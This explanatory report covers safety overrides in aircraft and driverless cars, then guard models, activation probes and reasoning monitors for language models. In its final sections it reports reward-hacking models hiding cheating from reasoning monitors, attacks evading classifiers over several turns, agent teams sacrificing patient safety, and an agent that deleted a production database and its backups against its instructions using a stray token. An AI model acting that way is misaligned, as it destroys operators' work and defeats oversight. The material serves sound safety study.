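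Lockheed Martin credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) reports that the head of the company's Israeli division gave the same figures in December 2026 when announcing that Israel would install the system. The US Navy is also going to install it on two types of aircraft, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS*. These figures leave out any crashes that the system failed to prevent. But in cases like the one in 2016, when the pilot was unconscious and the aircraft was diving, the aircraft would almost certainly have crashed without the system.

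This success was possible partly because the ground does not move, so the Air Force can map it in advance. Collisions between aircraft are harder to prevent, because each aircraft needs the positions of the others. A version of the system designed to prevent them did well in a 2017 flight test programme, but years later it still lacked a suitable encrypted data link, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Congressional report commends AFRL for life saving collision avoidance technology*.

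The F-16 also needs only one recovery manoeuvre, which pilots already know from training, so engineers could test it thoroughly. Their trials included 103 flights and 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure, according to the US Air Force's Air Combat Command.

The designers of Auto GCAS, a collision avoidance system, ranked its requirements in this order: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. The system must not activate during landing or refuelling, or if a subsystem it relies on has failed. A faulty navigation unit could otherwise make it roll the aircraft upside down and pull towards the ground. The pilot can interrupt a recovery or switch the system off.

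To keep false recoveries rare, the designers studied how long pilots would wait before pulling up. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at various angles and speeds, and recovered when they no longer felt comfortable. The designers concluded that a recovery would not be a nuisance if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. One pilot had predicted that pilots would switch the system off after a single false recovery.

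### MCAS and the single faulty sensor

Boeing's Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) lacked several of these safeguards. It was software on the 737 MAX airliner that used no machine learning. When the angle between the wings and the oncoming air became too high, MCAS tilted the stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. The aircraft had two sensors for this angle, but MCAS used only one of them on each flight.

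In October 2018, the sensor MCAS was using on Lion Air Flight 610 read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down although the aircraft was flying normally. The pilots corrected this, but the sensor reading was still wrong, so MCAS activated again a few seconds later. This repeated more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. In March 2019, MCAS acted on another false reading on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, which also crashed, killing 157 people.

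In both crashes, the protective function endangered the aircraft because the angle it received was wrong. Its response was correct for that angle, but a command that would have helped in a real emergency was disastrous in normal flight. An override controller needs enough power to overrule the main controller, and that power also determines how much damage it can do by mistake.

Auto GCAS's requirements address these weaknesses by barring it from acting after a supporting subsystem fails and by letting the pilot interrupt it. The 737 MAX pilots could stop MCAS by cutting electrical power to the stabiliser's motor, but Boeing had not described MCAS in their manuals before the first crash.

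Boeing's redesigned MCAS compares both sensors and stays off if they disagree. It activates only once each time the angle becomes too high, and the pilots can always overcome it by pulling back on the control column. Comparing two sensors cannot establish which one is right, but switching MCAS off is safe because pilots can fly the aircraft without it. Switching off a driverless car's emergency braking would be riskier, since there may be nobody on board ready to brake instead. The comparison also misses errors that affect both sensors in the same way, such as those caused by ice.

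### Waymo's validation layer

Waymo's driverless taxis have a separate onboard safety system with a similar purpose. According to Waymo's August 2026 account of lessons from its driving data, the system checks every path the driving software proposes against physical limits and traffic laws. If a path breaks a limit or risks a collision, the system acts as a "hard backstop".

Waymo's layer resembles Simplex, but the trusted part of a standard Simplex design is simple enough to verify, while Waymo's layer is itself based on AI and uses techniques such as reinforcement learning. It can therefore probably assess situations that are too complicated for a braking formula, but it may make mistakes on unfamiliar inputs. Waymo calls the layer independent but does not explain whether it has its own perception software or relies on the objects that the main system has detected.

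The answer matters for incidents such as those in 2026, when Waymo's cars drove into closed freeway lanes. Public documents do not record what the layer did in those incidents, so the following table is inferred from the general design.

| Error in the proposed path | Could a validation layer catch it? |
|---|---|
| It passes through a cyclist whom the car has detected | Yes, by predicting the collision |
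| It takes a bend too fast | Yes, if the layer's estimate of the road's grip is right |
| It crosses the path of a pedestrian whom the main system has missed | Only if the layer has its own perception and detects the pedestrian |
| It enters a flooded road after the car has detected the water | Only if the layer has a limit for water |
| It passes between cones into a closed lane | Only if the layer recognises the closure |

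Cones on a freeway may stand ten metres apart or more, and a car is about two metres wide, so a layer that has detected every cone can correctly calculate that the car will fit between them. The path breaks no physical limit and hits nothing, but it does break a traffic law. The layer can apply that law only if it recognises that the row of cones closes the lane. If neither the main system nor the layer recognises the closure, the layer will approve the path however strict its rules are.

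The layer could still prevent some harm. If the car later detected a worker or a parked lorry in the closed lane, the layer could reject any path that would hit them. But it would react much later than a human driver, and the car would still need room to stop.

Checking further ahead might catch a mistake earlier. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) argues that existing override systems focus on immediate dangers such as collisions. Its framework also checks whether a high-level command would still let the vehicle finish its journey without entering a restricted area. This could stop a car from taking a ramp that leads to a closed road, but only if someone has already marked the road as closed.

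Even when the layer recognises a bad path, the car still needs a better one. A car in a merging lane may have a lorry beside it, cones on the other side and fast traffic behind. Hard braking, the simplest backup command, could then cause a collision.

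## Stopping, pulling over and asking a human

When a self-driving car has no good path left, it should fall back to what engineers call the minimal risk condition, which nearly always means standing still. The name is misleading, because the remaining risk need not be the lowest available. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, points out that SAE J3016, the car industry's standard vocabulary for automated driving, requires only a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash.

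A stop in the middle of a junction can fit that wording. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, therefore wants the definition to include a minimum standard that any such stop must meet. He also says that a car that pauses in a live lane, where a human driver would not, arguably belongs in a lower class of automation, one that relies on a person to take over.

A floor would rule out the worst stops, but no single response is safe everywhere:

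| Response | Where it helps | Where it can do harm |
|---|---|---|
| Stop in the lane | After a collision, when someone may be under the car | In the path of an ambulance, or on tram tracks |
| Pull over | After a breakdown in fast traffic | When someone is trapped under the car |
| Carry on slowly | At a traffic light without power | On a flooded road |
| Wait for a human | In a single odd situation | When hundreds of cars ask at once |

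Correcting one response can cause the opposite problem, as floods show. The Waymo car in San Antonio failed to stop for deep water. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that in November 2026 several Waymo cars could not get through flooded streets in San Francisco and caused traffic jams, so the company paused its service there. Blocking traffic is usually less harmful than driving into deep water, but not when it holds up a fire engine.

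### The car that pulled over with a pedestrian underneath

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, was crossing a junction in San Francisco beside a Nissan with a human driver. The Nissan hit a pedestrian and threw her into the taxi's lane. Cruise (2024) later published an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which includes a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Together with Koopman's reconstruction, it gives this sequence:

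| Seconds from the taxi's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian |
| −0.8 | She lands in the taxi's lane |
| 0 | The taxi hits her at 18.6 mph, then runs over her |
| 1.8 | It stops for less than a tenth of a second and starts to pull over |
| Within 5 | Remote staff connect to the car, which is already moving |
| 5.8 | The car detects abnormal wheel movement and begins to stop |
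| 8.8 | It comes to rest after dragging her about 20 feet |

Cruise's software was designed to make an emergency stop after a frontal collision, but to move to the outermost lane and stop there after a side collision. It located the impact using the positions of objects it had been tracking just before it happened. At that moment, the pedestrian was so close that the car's body blocked the relevant lidar sensors' view of all of her except a raised leg. The software placed her beside the car and inferred a side collision.

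Even then the car should have stayed where it was, because it was already in the outermost lane. But the map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software looked for a stopping place further on. Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed. The car followed its rules, but it had the pedestrian's position wrong and its map contained an error. A camera on its left side showed her feet and lower legs throughout, but the software neither classified nor tracked them.

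Exponent concluded that the car's first impact with the pedestrian might have happened even if the car had reacted to the Nissan's collision with her. Koopman disagrees, citing a calculation in the same report that braking as soon as she entered the lane would have avoided hitting her. They agree about the pullover, and Exponent says an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

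Koopman proposes that a car wait briefly for remote staff after any collision, even if it blocks traffic. The wait could have been short in this case, since staff connected within five seconds. Koopman suspects that Cruise made clearing the lane a priority partly because of public criticism of earlier incidents in which its cars had stopped in traffic. If so, Cruise made pulling over more dangerous by trying to reduce the nuisance of stopped cars, much as Uber delayed its car's braking by trying to avoid false alarms.

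The human response also failed. Remote staff had seen and heard the collision, but Koopman found no sign that they called the emergency services, and a bystander called them instead. Cruise's incident team first labelled the crash minor, and the company abandoned its written response plan because it was "too manually intensive".

The law firm worked for Cruise and General Motors, and Stanford CIS notes that the firm's report contains nothing about General Motors' internal discussions. Koopman advises readers to assume that the report favours Cruise, which makes its admissions about the pullover more credible. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash. Autonomous Vehicle International reported that Cruise then recalled 950 cars because their software could make them pull over after a collision when they should have stayed still.

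According to the NTSB, a Waymo car that hit a student in Santa Monica stopped in its lane and stayed there while a remote agent called 911, and it moved to the kerb only when the agent directed it there. The student had minor injuries and had already walked to the kerb.

### The San Francisco blackout

Waiting for a human is a good rule for one car after one crash, but on 20 December 2025 it failed for much of a fleet. A substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the affected area. Waymo (2026) reported to the state's Public Utilities Commission that 829 of its cars drove there at some point between noon and 11 p.m.

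The cars treated dark signals as four-way stops and crossed more than 7,000 of them that day, but in some cases a car first requested confirmation from remote staff and stood still until somebody answered. Waymo had introduced these confirmations as a precaution when its service was small. They had worked in smaller outages and caused no notable trouble during the first hours of this one.

At about 5 p.m. the requests rose far above their usual number. Staff could not keep up, and some of the waiting cars blocked junctions. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. and began parking its cars or returning them to their depots. It had not stopped sooner partly because it wanted passengers to reach their destinations, and the power company had been too optimistic about when it would restore power, according to The Voice of San Francisco.

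Waymo recorded 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which a car could not proceed without outside help. The count includes repeat stops by the same car and stops with other causes, such as ordinary congestion, so it can't be used to calculate a failure rate for dark signals. More than 96% of the stops ended when the car drove on by itself. Waymo at first withheld the figures as a trade secret, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026).

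The remaining stops could still do serious harm. The county's transportation authority, SFCTA, reports that people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout. City staff called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times, and one caller spent 53 minutes on hold. People who needed a car moved could therefore wait a long time to reach a human, just as cars that needed an answer could.

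### How the backlog grows

An example with invented numbers shows how a company can seem to have plenty of staff and still be overwhelmed by requests. Suppose it has 1,000 cars on the road, and each has a 4% chance of sending a request in any minute, for an average of 40 requests a minute. If the cars run into trouble independently, the number will rarely exceed 60, so staff who can answer 80 a minute are more than enough.

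Now a blackout raises the chance to 20% for every car at once. Staff receive 200 requests a minute and still answer 80, so the queue grows by 120 a minute. After five minutes, 600 cars are waiting. The next car to ask has to wait

600 / 80 = 7.5 minutes,

although each answer takes no longer than before.

This assumes that requests keep arriving at the same rate. In reality, a waiting car sends no new requests, so with a fixed fleet the queue would grow more slowly and then level off. With these numbers, it would level off with 600 cars, more than half the fleet, standing in the road. The 400 cars still moving would send 80 requests a minute, exactly as many as staff can answer.

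Over the first five minutes, doubling the staff would cut the simple backlog from 600 cars to 200, while halving the number of requests would cut it to 100. Reducing requests is also more practical, because they all concern the same event. Once someone has established that a district has no power, each car there needs help only with what is specific to its own junction.

A team of remote staff large enough for scattered problems is therefore too small when one problem affects many cars at once. Waymo's request rates are not public, but its *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 remote agents were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 cars. If all 829 cars in the blackout area had asked for help at once, each agent would have had about 12 of them to handle, plus any requests from other cities.

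### Waymo's changes and its critics

Waymo can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives its cars more context and reduces how often they ask humans for help. A sudden rise in questions about dark traffic signals also triggers an internal alert, so staff can respond earlier. Waymo told the city that it had introduced a form of triage for operational problems and given hotline staff more training. Marking a region is the most promising of these changes because one human judgement then applies to every car in it, but it works only for kinds of event that somebody has prepared the system to mark.

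Koopman told Fortune that Waymo's problems during the blackout looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. He thought Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars began to have trouble, and asked what would have happened in an earthquake.

Smith's criticism extends to the system's design. Photographs showed some taxis blocking others, so clearing a jam could require freeing particular cars first. That is hard if the system treats each car as independent. If requests are answered in order of arrival, staff might spend time on a car that cannot move until the one in front of it does. Smith also suspected that the industry has poor methods for sorting and reassigning requests once they exceed the available staff, which would make delays longer than the staff shortage alone would.

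He also raised the possibility that the cars could not reach anyone. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the outage did knock out cellular networks. Waymo blames the backlog instead, but an earthquake could easily cause both a backlog and lost connections, and more staff would not help a car without a connection.

Regulators have asked about such plans without setting a public standard for them. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) records that commission staff requested Waymo's procedures for protecting riders during major disruptions in May 2026 and approved its expansion into more of California in August. San Diego's transit agency had objected that stalled cars could block its buses and trolleys, citing the blackout. Staff replied that safe operation on the road was a matter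 for the Department of Motor Vehicles. Before the approval, the fleet had stalled again over the Fourth of July, when Waymo cars ran out of charge and blocked traffic in San Francisco, according to Popa (2026), in *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4*.

### How quickly a person can take over

A car can ask the person inside it for help without waiting in a queue, but that person needs time to understand the situation. *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies, most of them simulator experiments in which the car asks the driver to take control. Drivers took about 2.7 seconds on average to do so. They responded faster when the situation was urgent, when the request used sound or vibration, and when they had already practised a takeover. Holding a phone or looking at another task slowed them down.

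Average takeover times hide the slow responses that matter most for safety. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 drivers in a motorway simulator to take control when there was no emergency. The typical driver took between four and five seconds, or about six while reading, and the slowest took nearly 26. At 70 mph a car covers about 190 metres in six seconds. A driver who has taken the wheel may not yet understand what is wrong, so these times are lower limits on how long a good decision takes.

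Drivers who expect the system to cope may not intervene even when they are watching. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) tested this on a track. Drivers supervised a car that steered and braked reliably for about half an hour, then met a stationary object that it would not avoid. They had been told about the system's limits, and reminders kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. 21 of the 76 drivers still crashed while looking at the object, so a camera that checks where the driver is looking would not have detected a problem.

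This is automation complacency, in which people check a system less, or trust it too long, because it usually works. In a laboratory study by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), people flew a simple simulator while an automatic system monitored the engines. They missed far more of the system's failures when its reliability was constant than when it varied. They did well when monitoring the engines was their only task, which suggests that when they had other tasks, they shifted their attention to work that seemed to need it more. That is usually sensible, but it makes supervision weakest for the systems that fail least often.

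### Skills that fade

A person who takes over in time must also be able to do the job. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots' hand-flying skills had held up fairly well, even though they seldom practised them. They had more trouble with the mental tasks of manual flying that an emergency demands, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display or recognising a failed instrument.

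Evidence from medicine suggests that skill can fade within months. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced an AI system for spotting growths during colonoscopy. In examinations done without the AI, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients before the system was introduced and 22.4% afterwards. The study did not assign patients at random, so differences in patients or workload may explain part of the drop.

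Remote staff get constant practice at answering small questions but very little at handling disasters. Koopman recommends regularly rehearsing the response to a crash, and found no mention of Cruise doing so.

### Remote help, a supervisor on board, or neither in time

Remote assistance avoids some of these problems. The agent is at work and expecting questions, and the car has usually stopped before it requests help. Waymo's agents give advice but do not steer, and the typical one-way delay is 150 milliseconds from American centres and 250 milliseconds from those abroad. Such delays hardly matter when the car is stationary, but they matter more if staff drive it remotely, as Tesla's may at up to 10 mph. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, cites research indicating that a delay of 300 milliseconds could make remote driving dangerous. None of the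 seven companies Markey questioned would disclose how often remote staff help their cars.

But a human agent can give the wrong answer. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a Waymo car in Austin that correctly stopped for a school bus picking up children in January 2026, then asked an agent in Michigan whether the bus had its signals on. The agent answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt, and five human drivers also passed the bus.

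The companies told Markey that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. That is plausible if an agent suggests driving into an obstacle that the car has detected. It is much less plausible when the car requests help with something it cannot assess, because it has little basis for rejecting the answer.

Waymo's agents also do not watch the cars continuously, so a car that confidently misjudges its situation, for example by mistaking a row of cones for an open lane, may never request help. Cruise's taxi began its pullover without waiting for advice.

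A supervisor on board can act without being asked. Koopman argues that a supervisor could have prevented the dragging and would probably have eased or avoided mass stoppages, because every stranded car would have had its own driver. The case for supervisors is strongest while a system still makes mistakes often enough to keep them alert. Their attention declines as mistakes become rare, and Uber's fatal crash in 2018 happened with an operator in the driver's seat. Supervisors also remove most of the economic reason for a driverless taxi.

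The remaining option is a car that never needs a person to respond within a fixed time. When the traffic lights are out at a junction, it crosses by the four-way-stop rule without human confirmation. After a collision, it stays still until it has located everyone, and if it loses its connection, it leaves the traffic lane. Several companies told Markey that their cars already pull over when they cannot reach staff in time. Pulling over requires the car to find a suitable place without advice, which is doubtful on a gridlocked street or at a junction where a police officer is directing traffic.

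People still have work to do in such a design, but their delays cause inconvenience rather than danger. The operator can also protect these workers from overload by limiting how many cars are on the road. If a company can retrieve 20 stranded cars an hour, software in the individual cars can't remove the risk of sending 800 into a spreading blackout.

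## Guard models, probes and permissions around language models

Protection around language models has to work mostly without people. Remote staff who help a driverless taxi usually deal with a car that has already stopped, but a software agent keeps working and can do lasting damage in less time than a person needs to read a warning. In April 2026, one agent deleted a company's production database and the attached backups in nine seconds, according to the company's founder, Jer Crane.

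| Layer | What it examines | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Input classifier | The user's request | Harm that arises later, during the task |
| Output classifier | The reply | Actions that the reply does not mention |
| Activation probe | The model's internal values | Any property that nobody trained it to detect |
| Second model as monitor | The conversation and the agent's actions | Whatever the log leaves out |
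| Reasoning monitor | The model's written working | Considerations that the model does not write down |
| Permissions | The command and the account behind it | Harm done with permitted commands |
| Backups and delayed deletion | Nothing; they keep a way back | Harm that nobody can undo, such as a leaked secret |

Input and output classifiers are often guard models trained to recognise categories of harm. Khatri (2026), in *Undercurrent*, notes that they work alongside any other model because they need only its text. A developer can also give a general-purpose model written instructions and have it judge each conversation, but Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, estimate that checking everything with a comparably capable model could double the cost of the service.

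Many models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer or act. A monitor can read this reasoning too, and it may contain a plan or a guess that never reaches the reply. OpenAI's *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025) reported that a monitor caught far more cheating on programming tasks when it could read the reasoning as well as the actions. It also found that rewarding a model for reasoning that satisfies the monitor can teach the model to cheat without mentioning it in the reasoning.

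Even without such training, the reasoning can be incomplete. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, added hints about the answers to test questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned this only 25% of the time. A line such as "I'll guess which database this is" is a good reason to stop an agent. Newer models may disclose more, but the absence of such a line is still only a weak reason to trust an agent.

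### How a probe works

As a language model processes text, it computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. If x_j is the list for token j, n is the number of tokens and w is a list of learned weights, the simplest probe computes

score = (1/n) Σ_j w · x_j.

The probe multiplies each activation by its weight, adds up the results for each token and averages these sums over all tokens to get a score. The sigmoid function σ(score + b), where b is a learned constant, turns the score into a number between 0 and 1. The probe raises an alarm if this number exceeds a threshold τ.

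Developers find w and b from labelled examples, as they would for any small classifier. The language model already computes the activations, so the probe adds very little computation. In the study by Kramár and colleagues, probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as a language model doing the same job. A probe can also raise an alarm before the model writes anything.

### Very long prompts

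Kramár and colleagues built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. This is hard because such requests closely resemble ordinary security work. They trained most of the probes only on short prompts, then tested them on prompts that combined a request with entire codebases and averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

| Classifier | Missed attacks, short prompts | Missed attacks, long prompts | False alarms, short prompts | False alarms, long prompts |
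|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged linear probe | 13.7% | 99.1% | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| Redesigned probe | 8.6% | 3.0% | 0.7% | 1.2% |
| Attention probe, switched to highest-scoring tokens | 8.4% | 0.0% | 1.9% | 44.0% |
| Probe trained on highest-scoring tokens (20 scorers) | 9.5% | 0.0% | 1.1% | 82.1% |
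| Gemini 2.5 Flash with instructions | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with instructions | 11.4% | 55.4% | 0.7% | 0.2% |

The averaged probe fails because the harmless tokens in a long input dilute the signal. Suppose a harmful request has 50 tokens that score 4 each, and harmless code scores −1 per token. The request averages 4 on its own, but adding 900,000 tokens of code brings the average to almost exactly −1, which is what the code would average without the request.

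An attention probe learns to give important tokens more weight, but in a long enough prompt the ordinary tokens can still outweigh them. If each of the 50 harmful tokens counts 150 times as much as an ordinary one, together they supply 89% of the total weight in a prompt of 1,000 tokens, but only 0.8% in the long prompt.

The redesigned probe computes a weighted average inside every stretch of ten consecutive tokens and keeps the highest result, so harmless text elsewhere can no longer lower the score. But each additional stretch is another chance of a false alarm. If one harmless stretch in a million scored above the threshold, independently of the others, a prompt of 1,000 tokens would set off a false alarm about 0.1% of the time and one of 900,000 tokens 59% of the time. This probably explains the 44% and 82% in the table, where the probes kept the highest-scoring single tokens. Those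 two probes missed no long attacks, so an operator who looked only at misses would have chosen them.

Training on long prompts worked about as well as the redesign but cost 22 times as much as training on short ones, mainly because the activations did not fit in the processors' memory. Google has since used the study's findings in deploying probes on Gemini.

The redesign solved only the problem of length. In conversations that became harmful over several turns, the redesigned probe missed 26.3% of attacks and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 13.5%. People who try to evade detection can still get past every classifier in the study.

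The researchers set the thresholds by counting a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, because attacks are rare. If one request in 10,000 were an attack, about one in 78 of the redesigned probe's alarms on short prompts would be real. That is too few to justify blocking every flagged request, but enough to help decide which requests to examine more closely.

### Cascades

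A cascade uses the cheap probe on everything and the expensive model only on doubtful cases. It has two thresholds. If p is the probe's output for a request, the cascade

accepts the request if p ≤ τ₁, asks the language model if τ₁ < p < τ₂, and rejects the request if p ≥ τ₂.

Moving the thresholds apart sends more requests to the language model. When Kramár and colleagues sent about 8% of requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the probe and Flash together made fewer errors, by their weighted measure, than either alone. One cascade did better than Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of the cost. The margins of error overlap, so the saving is much better established than the gain in accuracy. Beyond a certain point, sending more requests to Flash made the results worse.

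This design is weakest at the lower threshold, because the second model never receives a request that the probe confidently accepts. An averaged linear probe in front of Flash would accept nearly all the attacks in long prompts, although Flash alone would catch about 94% of them. An operator could send every very long prompt straight to the language model, at greater expense, but would have to test that model on long prompts first, because Flash Lite, the cheaper version, missed more than half of the attacks in them.

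### When the data or the model changes

A probe's weights and threshold are fixed when its developers finish training it, but the conversations it monitors, and often the language model itself, keep changing.

How well a probe works on new kinds of conversation depends heavily on what it is meant to detect. Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, trained probes on artificial conversations to recognise high-stakes situations, replies that could injure someone, and replies that follow the user's instructions. Within any one kind of conversation, a probe made half its total improvement after roughly 7 to 11 examples, whichever property it was learning. But when a probe was trained on one kind and tested on the others, its typical AUROC was 0.98 for high stakes, 0.86 for harmful replies and 0.80 for following instructions. A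 reply can fail to follow an instruction in many unrelated ways, so a developer who wants to detect that failure needs examples of each.

Updates to the model are a greater hazard. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on two small open models, then changed the models in 12 ways without changing the probes. Storing a model's numbers less precisely, which companies do to save memory, lowered a probe's AUROC by 0.05 or more in only about 2% of cases. Further training did so in 43% to 54% of cases. Probes for personal information were affected most, and probes for requests that a model should refuse were affected least.

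The updated models usually still contained the information the probes needed. New probes that Duan trained on these models recovered most of the lost performance, so the updates had mainly moved the signal to a slightly different combination of activations. Another repair realigned the activations without new labels, and it worked in all 111 cases that needed one. But an outdated probe still produces scores in the usual range, so the need for repair may go unnoticed. Duan therefore recommends testing the probes again after any additional training.

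Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, moved probes to entirely different models. Two models' activations are not directly comparable, so the method describes each input by how it relates to a few hundred fixed examples, called anchors. If u holds the activations for the input and v those for an anchor, the relation is the angle between them:

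angle = arccos[(u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)].

Each model's description of an input then has the same number of angles in the same order. On average, the transferred probes kept at least 85% of their above-chance performance on the original model, but some lost much more. A probe that predicted whether a model would solve a mathematics problem had an AUROC of only 52% on GPT-OSS-20B, while a probe trained on that model reached 79%. An operator would need labelled examples from the new model to detect such a failure.

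Because of rounding, the same model gives slightly different activations depending on how many requests a processor handles at once and how precisely it stores numbers. Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, found that this changed only 0.076% of probe verdicts on identical prompts. While a model is writing, however, a rounding difference can make it choose a different word, after which the two versions of the reply diverge. Where the texts had diverged, 12.9% of verdicts changed. These probes classified film reviews and spam, so the rates for safety probes may differ, but the result explains why an operator may be unable to reproduce an alarm by running the same request again.

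### Failing open or closed

A monitor can also fail by returning no result. Khatri's *Undercurrent*, an open-source tool for running probes on live models, lets the operator set a time limit for a probe, such as 250 milliseconds. If the probe crashes or takes too long, the tool either lets the model's reply continue (failing open) or cuts it off (failing closed). Khatri considers failing open suitable for quality monitors, and failing closed suitable where an unchecked reply would be worse than an unfinished one.

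Suppose a service handles a million requests a day, 100 of them harmful, and the probe times out on 0.5%. Failing open leaves 5,000 requests a day unchecked, including, on average, one harmful request every two days. Failing closed interrupts 5,000 requests a day, nearly all of them harmless. For a chatbot with other protective layers, failing open looks reasonable. But if the probe stops working altogether, failing open means only those other layers can catch the 100 harmful requests a day, and failing closed shuts down the service.

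The choice is easier with agents because an operator can make it separately for each action. An agent can keep only its reading permissions until the monitor recovers, since delaying an action such as deleting a file does little harm. For this to work, the check has to finish before the command runs. In one widely used program for serving models, Khatri's tool can stop a reply only after at least one more token. That delay hardly matters in prose, but the stop could come too late if the extra token completes a command that the system runs immediately.

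### Teams that check one another's work

Instead of adding a separate monitor, developers might expect agents in a team to catch one another's mistakes. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model. In one task, the agents had to write software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average.

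The two goals were incompatible by design. Of 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, and meeting the safety goal required treating at least 27. Each treated patient cost $4,000 and each of the others $500, so the average cost was at least $1,445 per patient. The agents had to choose which goal to sacrifice, and teams sacrificed safety more often than single agents did. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the test, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for software written by teams than for software written by single agents. The gap was 35 or 36 points for two Opus models and at most 5 for the two weakest models.

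The order reversed on a second task, recommending news articles while keeping out misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models' gaps were 12 to 17 points. A developer therefore can't predict a team's behaviour from tests of the model on its own, or from the same team's behaviour on another task.

Much of the gap in the sepsis task came from diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Programmers who had each received one part of the software seldom ran the whole program on real data. When they found that it missed sick patients, they were less likely than a single agent to fix it. Srinivasan and colleagues estimated a single agent's average advantage at 24 percentage points, which fell to 4 once they accounted for whether anyone had tested the software, discovered the harm and tried to fix it. The same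 behaviour explained much less of the gap in the news task.

Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when reviewers were instructed to consider the safety of the whole system. A group chat helped two models somewhat on the sepsis task but was also unreliable. Naming one programmer as safety lead, with authority to change any file, worked well with some models and poorly with others. The most dependable arrangement combined a safety lead with a written safety specification from the manager, although one model's teams still fell 8 points short on the news task. The specification alone hardly changed how often agents tested the software, so it probably worked by making their individual decisions more cautious.

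All the models came from one company, and another Claude model read the transcripts to judge which agents had tested or ignored what. The comparison also measures teams against a single agent rather than an ideal. Still, it suggests why a reviewer can be a weak protective layer. A reviewer who approves one part at a time may never examine the whole result, and may lack the authority to repair it.

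### The deleted database

The deletion in April 2026 was also possible because an agent had authority to change anything. PocketOS makes software for car rental companies. An agent in the programming tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the company's test environment when it found a mismatch in its login details. TechRepublic's *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* reports that the agent, without being asked, deleted a storage volume at the cloud provider Railway to solve the problem. The volume held the production database and its backups. The agent's instructions prohibited destructive commands unless somebody explicitly asked for them.

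To delete the volume, the agent needed a token, a kind of password for programs, and it found one in an unrelated file. The Daily WTF's *Empty Pockets* quotes the founder's explanation that PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses and did not know it also allowed deletions. The command looked legitimate to Railway because it came with a valid token, as Abdelwahab explains for the company in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it wrote that it had guessed instead of checking.

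Railway later recovered the data. According to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data*, customers who deleted a volume on Railway's website had 48 hours to reverse the deletion, while a deletion ordered by a program took effect immediately. Railway has since extended the 48-hour window to deletions ordered by programs.

From these accounts, one can estimate what each layer would have done:

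| Layer | Would it have prevented the loss? |
|---|---|
| Input classifier | No; the request was for routine work |
| Written instructions to the agent | No; they were in place and the agent ignored them |
| Activation probe | Perhaps, if somebody had trained one to detect high-stakes actions |
| Reasoning monitor | Perhaps, if the agent wrote down that it was guessing |
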